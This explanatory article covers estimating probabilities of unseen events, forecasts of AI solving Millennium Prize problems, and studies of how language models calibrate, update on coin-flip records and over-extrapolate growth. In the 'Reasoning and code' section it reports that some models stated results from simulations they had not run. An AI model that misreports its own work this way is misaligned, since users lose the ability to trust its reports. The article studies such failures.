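P = w₁P₁ + w₂P₂ + … + w₀P₀

Here w₁ is the probability that the first model is right and P₁ is its estimate. The last term covers the possibility that all the models are wrong, and P₀ is a rough guess for that case. The weights add up to 1.

An estimate for the wall could give 50% weight to the model in which nothing has changed, where the chance of a flood is 1.2%, and 40% to the model in which draining the marsh doubled the rate, where it is 2.1%. The remaining 10% is for the possibility that neither model is right. If the chance of a flood in that case is 10%, the total is 0.6% + 0.84% + 1.0%, or about 2.4%, and about two-fifths of that comes from the least certain term.

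That term matters even more when the models give tiny probabilities. Suppose an engineer's model gives a flood a one-in-a-million chance, but there is a 1% chance that the model is badly wrong, in which case a flood has a 1% chance. The total probability is about one in 10,000, a hundred times the engineer's figure. The best guide to w₀ and P₀ is how often similar models have failed before, since neither value can come from the models.

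If the flood comes, Bayes' rule multiplies each model's weight by the probability it gave to a flood, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. The weight on "neither" rises from 10% to 41%.

### The Millennium Prize forecasts

Since 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered a million dollars for each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Six were still open at the start of 2026, and forecasters had already been asking when AI would solve one.

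In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving a problem of this kind was about 2054 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and forecasts its progress, gave it a 7% chance by the end of 2027. In the summer of 2026, the top human and AI forecasters gave it a 5% chance of happening that year (Alexander, 2026, *The AI Forecasting Agenda*).

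Other groups thought it more likely. In *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), on the public forecasting site Metaculus, 17 forecasters had a median date of December 2035 and gave a 26.5% chance of a solution before 2030. In *Will an unsolved millenium prize problem be solved by AI*, a play-money market on Manifold, the price before the result implied a 27% chance by the end of 2027. Forecasters did well in clearthis and Caracoa's *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, where 73 of them gave a 1% chance of a solution before July 2025 and there was none.

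These probabilities don't all measure the same thing. In Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland gives 2% by 2027, 40% by 2030 and 80% by 2040. The question required the Clay institute to accept the solution, and the institute's rules require a wait of at least two years after publication, so Mayland's 2% was mostly a forecast about that rule. It may well score as correct, but it would have badly misled a reader who only wanted to know what AI was about to do. The panel's experts and superforecasters both had medians of about 20% for 2030, and Mayland suspected that the rules had lowered those forecasts too.

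### What happened

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published on 8 September 2026, presents a proof by an internal AI system that the equations of fluid motion can develop a singularity, a point where they break down, in finite time. The question had been open for roughly 90 years. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem and that the proof passed a formal check in the programming language Lean.

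According to OpenAI's account, quoted in Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company heard rumours on 1 September that two of the Millennium Prize problems had been solved, tried its new model on all the open ones, and had a solution to Navier–Stokes on 5 September, after about 88 hours. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that the model had been in training only since late August, and quotes the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown as saying, "We didn't expect it to solve any."

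The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed less than eleven weeks after OpenAI's announcement. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean.

Near misses gave forecasters some warning. In July, AI settled the Jacobian conjecture, an algebra problem nearly a century old, and Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*, already called it "yet another" such result. Other evidence was private at the time. According to Willison, two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, made a breakthrough on related fluid equations with the help of AI on 15 August, but the public learned about it only in September.

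### The starting date decides the answer

No AI had solved a Millennium Prize Problem before 2026, so the count of past successes is zero. By the start of 2026, the record covers 26 years without a success if it starts in 2000, when the prizes were established, but only one if it starts in 2025.

| Forecast | Record from 2000 | Record from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| During 2026, made on 1 January | 3.6% | 33% |
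| Rest of 2026, made on 1 July | 1.9% | 25% |
| By the end of 2027, made on 1 January 2026 | 6.9% | 50% |

The first and last rows use the rule of succession, and the middle row uses the continuous formula because it covers half a year. Changing the start of the record multiplies the answer by 7 to 13. Switching from Laplace's prior to Jeffreys's changes it by at most a factor of two.

The cautious forecasts are similar to estimates from the long record. Todd's 7% almost exactly matches the figure in the last row. In the continuous formula, the median wait for a first event equals the length of the record, so someone counting from 2000 at the end of 2024 would have expected a solution around 2050, close to the survey's 2054. The researchers may not have reasoned this way, but their answer added little information beyond the count.

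The long record is hard to defend, because years in which an event was impossible should not count, and no AI system in 2005 could have written such a proof. But it is hard to say when one first could have. A record starting around 2012, when deep learning took off, gives 6% for 2026. Starting in 2020, after the first large language models, gives 12.5%, and starting in 2023 gives 20%. Following the rule literally might even mean starting the record in late August 2026, when OpenAI began training the model, which would leave only a few days.

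Picking 2025 is easy now that we know the outcome. Some people did argue for an early date at the time. Mayland cites Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in early 2025 that a solution might be a year and a half away. But Mayland also had to judge whether this was hype, and a forecaster who believed every such statement by a company head would have accepted many that never came true.

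One check is to apply the same starting date to things that AI still hasn't done. Counting from 2025 gives a 33% chance in 2026 to any feat that AI had not managed by the end of 2025, however hard. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI testing organisation METR, named five hard tasks and gave AI a 20% chance of doing each one that year. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), Cotra's review in mid-August, says that AI had achieved one of them "in spirit", which was to produce a paper fit for a top mathematics or theoretical computer science venue. AI was nowhere near organising a wedding for 100 guests, another of the five. Five tasks are too few to settle much, but they show that 2025 does not work as a starting date for everything.

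A forecaster who averages the estimates doesn't have to pick one date. In July, a forecaster might have put 60% on the long record, 30% on the short one and 10% on neither, with a 10% chance of a solution if neither applied. These cases add 1.1, 7.5 and 1.0 percentage points, for a total of just under 10% for the rest of the year. I chose the weights after the event, so they don't show what a good forecaster would have estimated.

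### What one surprise can prove

Some events given a 5% probability should happen, so a single occurrence doesn't refute the forecast. It would refute only a forecast of exactly zero, but it does shift the odds between rival forecasters. Someone who said 25% gave the outcome five times as much probability as someone who said 5%, so a reader who trusted both equally should now favour the 25% forecaster by five to one. A reader who had trusted the 5% forecaster ten times as much should still favour that forecaster, by two to one.

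The Riemann proof adds less evidence against the forecasters than it seems to, because the same jump in ability lay behind both results. They are closer to one surprise than to two independent ones. Multiplying two 5% chances to get 1 in 400 assumes independence, so the forecasters shouldn't be judged by that figure.

A record in which the event hasn't happened is equally weak evidence about its probability. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) gives the example of a catastrophe with a 2% chance each year, where people who say roughly 0% will have the better record for decades, until it happens. The forecasters who gave 1% for a solution before July 2025 were right about the outcome, but we learn almost nothing from that about whether 1% was the right number.

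We need many forecasts to learn whether forecasters are too cautious about AI. Alexander writes that top forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, but that some experts don't think there is a problem.

### How forecasts of AI progress have fared

Most of the measured errors are underestimates of AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on three older tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Todd forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems with known answers, by the end of 2026. AI reached 40% a year early and 94% by September.

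Todd attributes the misses partly to often forecasting halfway between the faster trend in AI progress since 2024 and the slower one before it. In early 2025 it wasn't clear whether the faster trend would last, but it did. Todd also expected a larger gap than there turned out to be between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas.

Cotra made much the same mistake about software. METR measures a task by how long it would take a human expert, and in January the best model succeeded about half the time at tasks of around five hours. The long-run trend pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra's January forecast was 24 hours, which included a small allowance for faster recent growth (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). A model released in February was already at about 12 hours, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 66, and by March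 Cotra expected more than 100 hours by the end of the year.

Extrapolation has also overestimated progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, described very rapid progress towards superintelligence. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), written by two of the scenario's authors, found that measured progress ran at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they revised to about 75% in July 2026. At the revised pace, the world was about four months behind the scenario after 15 months, a smaller error than many cautious forecasters made. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, the scenario predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes some forecasters who predicted about 90% on the same test by the end of the year, reasoning that scores climb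 quickly in the middle of an S-shaped curve. The actual score was 81%.

The larger gap is between tests and ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the task lengths implied by trends in test scores with those OpenAI and Google report from inside their companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated lengths are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. For the original *AI 2027* scenario, the ratios are 111 and 114. The gap may be partly because test tasks have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check, while work inside a company is messier. Even so, a forecast about company work based on the test trends would still be too high.

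The evidence supports giving the recent trend substantial weight for the quantity it measures, and much less for anything else. Cotra notes that the milestones in the January list were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI. A proof that Lean can check is about as well specified as a task can be, and the gap between test scores and the real event turned out to be small there, though it is large for a wedding. A forecaster can estimate the probability of crossing that gap separately, as one link in a chain, instead of assuming that the event will follow from rising test scores.

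## What a model's own probabilities say about unseen events

Anyone with the counts could compute the estimates described so far. A language model also has its own probabilities, which are easy to get even for an event with no record. The evidence suggests that these probabilities are a poor substitute for a record, and that a model does much better when given one.

### What next-token training builds in

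In the first stage of training, developers grade the model's prediction of every token with the log score, which machine-learning researchers call *log loss*. If the model gave zero probability to a token that did come next, the total loss would be infinite, but the standard design rules this out. In its last step, the network computes a number for each possible next token, raises e to the power of that number, and divides the result by the sum of the results for all tokens. This always gives a probability above zero, so the model assigns some probability to every continuation, including "the river rose over the wall" for a river that never has.

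A language model gives every sentence some probability, which resembles Cromwell's rule, but this is the probability of the text, not of the event it describes. A sentence's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it shrinks with every extra word. If each of ten tokens has a probability of 30%, the sentence gets about 6 in a million, whether it reports a flood or a dry night. The same flood can also be described in thousands of ways, and the probability is split among them. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) point out that token-level calibration is of little use by itself, since old models that predicted each word from the previous two had it and mostly produced gibberish.

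When a model writes out a probability, nothing prevents it from writing 0, because "0" is a token like any other. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes a forecasting model that sometimes gave a probability of exactly 0 to outcomes that were merely unlikely. In one case, its reasoning had concluded only that the probability was "extremely low, almost zero". Extra safeguards in training made such answers less common.

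### Why a calibrated model produces falsehoods

Training on log loss pushes a model to give some probability to text it hasn't seen. Some of that probability goes to plausible but false statements, which researchers call *hallucinations*. Kalai and Vempala proved that a calibrated model must produce them about certain facts at roughly the rate of the missing mass.

The theorem concerns arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from a rule or from other facts, such as that a particular person had a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. Kalai and Vempala make the setting easy for the model by assuming that the world doesn't change, each document contains at most one such fact, and the training text has no errors. They also assume that false statements of this kind vastly outnumber true ones, and that the training data give no reason to favour one unseen statement over another.

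Calibration here means that all the statements a model produces with a given probability have an average frequency in real documents equal to that probability.

Suppose a million documents each report one person's lunch, and half of them report a lunch that appears nowhere else. By the Good–Turing estimate, about half of all future documents will also report lunches missing from the training data. A calibrated model therefore has to put about half of its probability on unseen lunches. The training data doesn't show which of these took place, so the model has to spread that half over all the plausible ones. If only one in a million of them is real, nearly all of the model's reports of unseen lunches are false. About half of its total output is then false, even though every training document was true.

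The simplest version of the bound holds with 99% probability:

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (true statements / false statements) − 7/√n

Here n is the number of training documents. For the lunches, the last two terms are 0.03 and 0.7 percentage points, so a perfectly calibrated model would produce falsehoods at least 49.3% of the time. Kalai and Vempala also show that no one can prove a lower bound much above the share of facts seen once.

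The result depends heavily on the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true and have the same expected frequency in text. Without the second condition, the term containing 300 grows by a factor of n. For a million documents, falsehoods would then have to outnumber truths by more than 300 million to one for the bound to be informative. *Innovation* (2026) separates two conclusions that are easy to confuse. If the missing mass is larger than the error terms, a calibrated model must produce some falsehoods. If the error terms are also small, the rate of falsehoods is close to the missing mass.

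Real models don't follow the formula closely. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) treated the bound as an equation and found that its coefficients varied widely with the type of model, its size and the data. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) extends the analysis to models that answer prompts, including those that reason or search.

The theorem is partly reassuring for forecasters, because a calibrated model reserves about the right total probability for statements missing from its training data. But the model has no basis for dividing that total among particular statements, so the probability it gives to one unseen lunch is almost no evidence of whether that lunch took place. The Good–Turing estimate has the same limit with power cuts.

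The lunches also differ from most events that people want forecasts for. They had already happened when someone wrote about them, and the theorem treats the world as fixed. They are also arbitrary, while a river's chance of flooding depends on rainfall and the height of the wall. Kalai and Vempala note that a model might do better with people who eat the same lunch every day, and that there is no statistical reason for it to get arithmetic wrong. So a model could have good grounds for an estimate about the river, but we can't tell from the theorem whether it does.

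Developers can lower the rate of falsehoods below the bound by giving up some calibration. OpenAI's later training of GPT-4 reduced its false statements but worsened its calibration on a multiple-choice exam.

### Impossible events and improbable ones

Sentence probabilities might still separate possible events from impossible ones, even if they can't show which lunch took place. Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*. They took sentences from psychology experiments and changed one word, so that one version described a possible event and the other an impossible one. A model scored a point when it gave the possible version the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%.

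One set of sentences began "The cure for the disease was discovered by the". The ending "doctor" describes a typical event, "patient" and "guest" describe unusual but possible ones, and "medication" and "stamp" describe impossible ones. Of the unusual and impossible endings, only "patient" and "medication" are related to the sentence's topic. Each comparison used 154 English pairs, and the scores below are the lowest and highest among 40 models.

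| Possible ending | Impossible ending | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| doctor | stamp | 96–100% |
| doctor | medication | 86–98% |
| patient | stamp | 87–99% |
| patient | medication | 69–79% |
| guest | stamp | 68–85% |
| guest | medication | 17–43% |

In the last row, every model did worse than guessing. The models usually gave more probability to a medication discovering a cure than to a guest discovering one. On a similar test in Mandarin, scores ranged from 22% to 50%. Larger models did no better in this comparison. Michaelov and colleagues also tracked ten models during training, ranging from 14 million to 12 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Those models improved on the other comparisons but never rose above chance on this one.

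The probability a language model gives a sentence seems to depend partly on whether its words usually go together. This is a serious fault for forecasting, because many unseen events involve things that people rarely mention together. For example, before a party balloon first caused a power cut, the word "balloon" would have been unusual in an electricity company's report.

The study tested only models from 2024 or earlier that had at most 14 billion parameters and had gone through only the first stage of training. In every impossible sentence, an object did something that only a living thing can do. The researchers also compared the probabilities of sentences without asking the models any questions. A model that gives "medication" the higher probability as the next word might still answer correctly if asked whether a medication can discover a cure. The scores are therefore weak evidence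 about how a current model would answer such questions, though they are good evidence against using the probability of a sentence as the probability of an event.

### Models that see a record of coin flips

Coin flips are a better test of forecasting, because anyone can calculate the right answer from the record. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) showed seven open models 100 flips of a coin with an unknown bias, one flip per message. Along the way, they asked for a prediction of the next flip, recorded the token probability of heads, and compared it with the rule of succession, (1 + heads)/(2 + flips). Each question included the running totals, so the models didn't need to count.

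The models were versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 from 2024, with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Their estimates usually moved in the right direction, but by the wrong amount. The smaller models often stayed too close to 50%, while the larger ones often went too far towards 0% or 100%. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model's average error ranged from 6.6 to 24.9 percentage points, depending on the coin.

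The error also depended on how the flips were divided among messages. For the smallest Qwen model, the average error was 26.4 points with one flip per message, 15.3 with ten per message and 18.2 with all of them in one message. Always answering 50% would have given an error of about 18 points. This model therefore gained little or nothing from seeing the flips, and with one flip per message it did worse than if it had ignored them and answered 50%.

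Another task in *BayesBench* tests recognising a situation separately from forecasting it. The models saw a viewer's film ratings, inferred which of four types the viewer was, and predicted the viewer's rating of one more film. Larger models identified the type more accurately but didn't reliably predict the rating better, so a model may choose the right reference class and still give a poor probability.

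Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*. They also read token probabilities, from small open models released in 2024 or earlier. Averaged over 50 prompt wordings, every model favoured heads before seeing any flips. Stating the coin's bias in words hardly helped. Models that had only been pretrained generally gave heads a probability of 60 to 80%, whatever percentage the prompt contained. Showing the models flips worked better. Three flips clearly improved their estimates, although some error remained even after 100. The researchers concluded that the models start from poor priors but update them roughly as Bayes' rule requires.

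To match the models' behaviour closely, though, Gupta and colleagues had to discount older flips. Their formula multiplies the running counts of heads and tails, including the imaginary flips that represent the prior, by a number slightly below 1 before adding each new flip. This makes the estimate fluctuate more when the record mixes heads and tails, but with a record of zeros it would also shrink the imaginary occurrence that keeps the estimate above zero. With an illustrative multiplier of 0.9, the estimate for the flood wall after 80 quiet years would be about 1 in 46,000, compared with 1 in 82 under Laplace's rule. Nobody has shown that models treat such a record this way.

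### What the extreme priors show

Other researchers had tried to measure the probabilities that models assign to a coin's possible biases before any flips, using a game with many rounds. In each round, the model was given the number of heads in 10 flips and predicted the number in 100 flips. That prediction set the coin's bias for the next round. After many rounds, the predictions gathered near 0 and 100, as if the model had started with all its probability on completely one-sided coins.

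In *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, Cui and Yu (2025) argue that the game can produce this result without any such belief. Suppose a model predicts the proportion of heads it has just seen. Its predictions will wander at random until a round has either no heads or all heads. The model will then predict that same proportion, and every later round will repeat it.

To tell the two explanations apart, Cui and Yu changed the number of heads in the opening round. A real prior should bring the predictions to the same value whatever the starting number. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's predictions did this, settling around 50%. GPT-4o mini's final predictions depended on the opening round in the way that repetition would produce. GPT-4o avoided predicting zero heads, so its games always drifted to 100%. The extreme results therefore don't show that the two GPT models have a prior that favors one-sided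 coins.

Of all the tests in these studies, the rounds with no heads come closest to a zero-count estimate. After 0 heads in 10 flips, the rule of succession predicts about 8 heads in the next 100. GPT-4o mini behaved as if the answer were 0, the observed frequency. But these were 2024 models, and they were prompted to reply with only a single number, so they could not write out any working.

### How much evidence the answer carries

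Two models can give the same probability and still respond very differently to new evidence. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave nine open models the same coin record, either as a list of flips or as a summary of the counts. They then added new flips, usually 16, and measured how much each model's estimate depended on the old record and how much on the new flips. The ratio of the two shows how many new flips carry the same weight as the old record.

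An ideal forecaster gives a record of 64 flips the same weight as 64 new flips, whether the record is a list or a summary. These models gave it the weight of 20 to 53 new flips when it was a list, and 9 to 151 when it was a summary. The models had 8 to 397 billion parameters and included several from 2026, and the largest came no closer to 64 than the smallest.

If the record contains no occurrences, such an error would show up when the event first happens. After 80 quiet years and one flood, the rule of succession gives a probability of 2/83, or 2.4%, for the next year. A model that treated the 80 years as if they were ten would give 2/13, or 15%.

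The form of the evidence also determined which of the model's probabilities responded to it. When the share of heads in the evidence rose by ten percentage points, Llama 3.1 8B's token probability of heads rose by about 7 points if the evidence was a list of flips, but hardly at all if it was a rate stated in words. The smaller models' stated estimates, by contrast, followed rates and counts much more closely than lists. This helps explain why a stated bias had so little effect in Gupta and colleagues' experiments, which used only token probabilities.

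Much of the problem went away when a model wrote out the counts before answering. It then weighted the 64 flips as if there were between 58 and 67 of them, in either form. But the answer followed the written count even when the count was wrong, so someone should check the count.

### Reasoning and code

Models also do better on harder problems when they write out their reasoning. *From Prompts to Posteriors* tested this by asking models to infer from a series of experiments which of eight classes an invented protein belonged to. In the simpler version, the prompt contained every probability needed for an exact answer. Without reasoning, models gave the correct class a probability over 30 percentage points lower than an exact Bayesian calculator did. With reasoning, recent open models came very close to the exact probabilities, and Gemma 4 31B identified the correct class as well as the calculator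 did.

A harder version had no exact formula. The models identified the need for a simulation, but some reported results from simulations they had not run. When Gemini 2.5 Pro had access to Python, it wrote a working simulation and again matched the calculator's performance.

These results show only how well a model can do the arithmetic, because the questions about invented proteins supplied all the probabilities that Bayes' rule needs. A real question about a flood supplies few or none of them, so a person or a search has to find the missing ones before the model can do the calculation.

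None of these tests with counts used the strongest models of late 2026, and none checked whether a model's answer for an event that had not occurred in n trials matched Laplace's rule, 1/(n+2). Readers can check this by describing to a model an invented machine that has run 10, 80 or 1,000 times without failing, and asking for the chance that it fails on the next run. Laplace's rule gives 8.3%, 1.2% and 0.1%. The machine should be invented because the model's training data may include facts about a real one that justify a different answer.

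### When the model has to infer the base rate

People usually ask for a probability without supplying a base rate. *OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) tested 16 models from eight companies on questions with and without a base rate. When the question gave the rate, such as an acceptance rate of 25%, all the models repeated it, with no bias in either direction.

The other questions described 60 everyday situations, such as someone taking an exam, and gave no rate. The researchers asked for the probability of success and, separately, for the probability of failure. The two answers should add up to 100%. They defined a model's *skew* as

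skew = success − (100 − failure)

and called a positive skew optimistic. If a model gives 70% for success and 40% for failure, its skew is +10.

All 16 models had a clear skew, which was positive for 14 of them. The positive skews ranged from +4.2 for Google's Gemini Pro 3.1 to +16.6 for Zhipu's GLM-4.7-flash, with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at +10.0. The other two models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (−5.1) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−7.7), had negative skews. Telling GPT-5.4 that AI systems tend to be too optimistic lowered its average estimate by only 3.6 points. Later training moved the skew in opposite directions in different model families.

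"Optimistic" is a misleading name for what the score measures. The score is the sum of the two answers minus 100, so it is the same whichever answer is too high. A model that gives 40% for success and 70% for failure has a skew of +10, although it rates failure as more likely. Cho and Koshiyama partly acknowledge this problem. GPT-5.4-mini's average answers were above 50% for both success and failure, which they described as inflation of both. The safer conclusion is that most of these models, on average, give too much probability to whatever outcome the question names.

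This skew could greatly distort the estimate for an unseen event. If a skew of +10 came equally from both answers, each would be 5 points too high, and a correct estimate of 1.2% would become 6.2%. But the situations in the test had sensible answers between 20% and 80%, so we don't know whether the error stays that large near zero.

Small changes to the description had large effects as well. In one situation, the researchers added a sentence saying either that a company's founder had ten years of experience in the industry or that the founder had never run a startup. Across the situations, switching from a favourable sentence to an unfavourable one moved GPT-5.4's estimates by 20.5 points and Claude Sonnet's by 25.8. Some movement is right, because a founder's experience is evidence. In another test, the evidence grew steadily stronger, but the estimates moved the wrong way at some point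 in 27 to 47% of cases, depending on the model, which is harder to justify.

### Which number to use

Studies that compare token probabilities, stated numbers and repeated answers disagree about which is best calibrated. Kim and Kang list one study that favours stated numbers over repeated sampling, another that favours token probabilities for less common questions, and a third that favours agreement among repeated answers over stated numbers. They show that the ranking can depend on how researchers compare the methods, even when the answers stay the same. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) adds that token probabilities may be less reliable in recent reasoning models.

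Most of this work is about how likely a model's answer to a factual question is to be correct. Choosing a method is easier for an unseen event, because two of the methods have faults that matter more when the probability is low.

| Method | Main problem with an unseen event | What it is still good for |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Follows wording and topic; may overshoot towards 0 or 1 | Research on open models |
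| Share of repeated yes-or-no answers | Close to zero for anything unlikely | Finding out whether the model's answer is stable |
| Stated number | May be exactly 0, or shift with the framing | The forecast itself, after the model has seen the counts |

Asking a model the same question several times is more useful when it answers with a number than when it answers yes or no. If it gives 1%, 1.5% and 12% on three attempts, the spread shows that its estimate isn't well founded.

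Asking for several estimates can also keep a model away from 0 and 100%. *Hearsay or Fact?* compared asking for one probability with asking for five, each with a weight, and taking their weighted average. It tested 15 set-ups, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, all from the second half of 2026. In every set-up, asking for five made answers at the ends of the scale less common, by 6.5 to 39.1 percentage points. In most, the estimates also moved less when new information arrived. The questions had no correct probabilities to compare with, so the test can't show whether the averages were more accurate.

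Asking about an event and its alternatives in the same conversation also helps. When *From Prompts to Posteriors* asked about related outcomes in separate chats, the answers usually broke basic rules of probability, for example by adding up to more than 100%. In a single conversation, the answers broke these rules in 10% of scenarios for Gemini 2.5 Pro and in one of 30 for Gemma 4 31B. But consistent answers can still be wrong, and separate chats are better for finding out how unstable a number is. One approach is to first ask for the chance of a flood and the chance of no flood in separate chats, and to distrust both numbers if their total is far from 100%.

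Giving the model the historical record makes the biggest difference, but giving it only the observed rate is risky when the event has never happened. That rate is 0%, which a forecaster should rule out, and the model may repeat it. It is better to supply the count, such as 0 floods in 80 years, and have a program calculate an estimate from it.

For the flood wall, the prompt could also include the 4 floods in 4,000 wall-years at similar walls. The model should write out both records, run the calculation in code, and only then adjust the result for anything the records leave out. Its general knowledge can help with that adjustment, for example by suggesting that draining a marsh upstream raises the risk. The two records together gave 0.11% a year. If the model's final answer is 5%, about 45 times higher, the user should ask what evidence about the river could justify the increase.

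## Overconfidence from continuing a pattern

A model given the historical record in its prompt still has to judge how long the record's pattern will last. If cases of a disease have doubled every week for a month, no week in the record shows a fall, but the growth has to end at some point. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) found in *Is Capability a Liability?* that more capable language models often forecast such series worse than less capable ones, because they extend the growth curve further. Other studies have found the opposite error of predicting too little change.

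### A strategy game with a hidden future

*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) uses new games of Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilisations found cities, raise money and fight wars, so that the answers to its questions cannot be in any training data. Computer players play against each other, and the forecasting model sees a report of the game at turn 60. The report has about 300 lines, with a list of events and tables of each civilisation's treasury, cities and technologies over time. The model then makes forecasts for every 30th turn from 90 to 270. Researchers can play out the rest of the game to get the answers immediately, and they can run as many games as they need to observe rare collapses.

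Some questions ask for a number, such as how much gold a civilisation will have at turn 240. The model answers with five *quantiles*: the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles. If its 10th percentile is 200 and its 90th is 1,200, it thinks there is a 10% chance of less than 200 gold and a 10% chance of more than 1,200. The researchers score these answers with the *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS), which adds up the Brier score over every possible threshold. Lower scores are better.

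They ranked 28 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.6, on an index that combines many capability tests, and compared that ranking with the models' forecasting accuracy. A correlation of +1 would mean that more capable models always forecast better, and −1 that they always forecast worse. The correlation was +0.67 for turn 90 but −0.42 for turn 270, though the second figure is uncertain (95% range −0.72 to −0.02). Many of the models are closely related, but keeping only the most capable model from each of 16 release families made the turn-270 correlation stronger, at −0.68.

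Nine models that Lee and colleagues asked about turn 60 itself made almost no mistakes, so misreading the reports doesn't explain the errors. The errors came from quantities that can collapse. Treasuries fell by more than 40% from their peak in 91% of games, and territory, population and the number of cities each declined in 35 to 48%. For all four, the correlation between a model's capability and its forecast accuracy at turn 270 was negative, although only the one for treasuries was clear on its own. The correlation was positive for the number of technologies, which can't fall, and for the overall score. More capable models also did better on the yes-or-no questions (+0.45), because a Brier score at one threshold doesn't measure how far a forecast overshoots.

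The game's computer players follow fixed rules, so the results may not carry over to the real world, where people adapt. There is also no useful human comparison yet. In a pilot with ten people and 24 questions, the average forecast did no better than spreading the probability evenly over the possible answers.

### How one percentile does the damage

Suppose a city reports 100, 200, 400 and 800 cases of a disease in four successive weeks. One model uses the doubling pattern and puts its 90th percentile on that curve. A cruder model uses only last week's rise of 400 cases and puts its 90th percentile on a straight line. Both put the 10th percentile at 400. Then the schools close, and the weekly count is 600 both six and twelve weeks later.

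Each percentile has its own penalty, the *pinball loss*, which contributes to the CRPS. For the 90th percentile, the loss is a tenth of the gap between the predicted value and the outcome if the outcome is lower, and nine-tenths if it is higher.

| | Six weeks ahead | Twelve weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 90th percentile on the doubling curve | 51,200 | 3,276,800 |
| Its penalty when the count is 600 | 5,060 | 327,620 |
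| 90th percentile on the straight line | 3,200 | 5,600 |
| Its penalty when the count is 600 | 260 | 500 |
| 10th percentile of both models | 400 | 400 |
| Its penalty when the count is 600 | 20 | 20 |

The penalty on the doubling curve grows 65-fold between the two dates, so one such series can outweigh hundreds of good forecasts in an average. Merrill and colleagues found the same pattern in the four quantities that can collapse. When they scored only the 90th percentile of the forecasts, the correlation between capability and accuracy fell from +0.78 at turn 90 to −0.57 at turn 270. The correlation for the 10th percentile stayed fairly flat.

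But the doubling curve is sometimes the right place for the 90th percentile. If growth did last six weeks, the model that followed the curve would receive no penalty, and the cruder model would receive a penalty of 43,200. On average, the curve is the better choice whenever growth has more than a 10% chance of lasting. If growth has a 20% chance of ending each week, it has a 26% chance of lasting six weeks but only a 7% chance of lasting twelve. The curve is then right at six weeks and badly wrong at twelve, which may be why capable models do better than cruder ones at short range and worse at long range.

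The study's detailed results also make it harder to call the error simple overconfidence, because more capable models gave wider ranges. At turn 270, only 61% of outcomes fell below the models' 90th percentile, instead of the correct 90%, though the more capable models came closer. They still scored worse, because the scoring heavily penalized their higher percentiles when the outcome was low. Lee and colleagues also report that about half of the treasuries at the last two dates fell below the 10th percentile, so the models gave far too little probability to a collapse.

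### Simulated epidemics and straight lines

Merrill and colleagues simulated 50 epidemics to find out which feature of the game causes the reversal. They used a standard model in which people move from susceptible to infected to recovered. Cases at first grow exponentially, because each infected person infects several others. Between day 70 and day 149, an intervention cuts transmission by 30 to 70%. The language models received the first 60 days as unlabelled numbers and forecast up to 210 days further. More capable models tended to be less accurate, with a correlation of −0.62 between capability and accuracy.

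In a control test, the series grew in a straight line before a similar drop, and the correlation was +0.61, or +0.70 when the drop was permanent. A drop alone therefore doesn't make capable models worse. The reversal requires accelerating growth followed by a break. The researchers didn't test accelerating growth that never breaks, where following the curve would presumably produce accurate forecasts.

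They also compared four versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, an open model from 2024. These were the 70-billion and 405-billion-parameter models, each with and without post-training (the stages that follow next-token training). Each version continued the numbers from 100 epidemics and 100 straight lines, ten times per series. The table gives the average CRPS at 210 days, leaving out the most extreme series at each end.

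| Llama 3.1 version | Epidemics | Straight lines |
|---|---|---|
| 70 billion, before post-training | 3,100 | 6.0 |
| 70 billion, after post-training | 1.1 million | 7.3 |
| 405 billion, before post-training | 67,000 | 5.8 |
| 405 billion, after post-training | 36 quadrillion | 5.8 |

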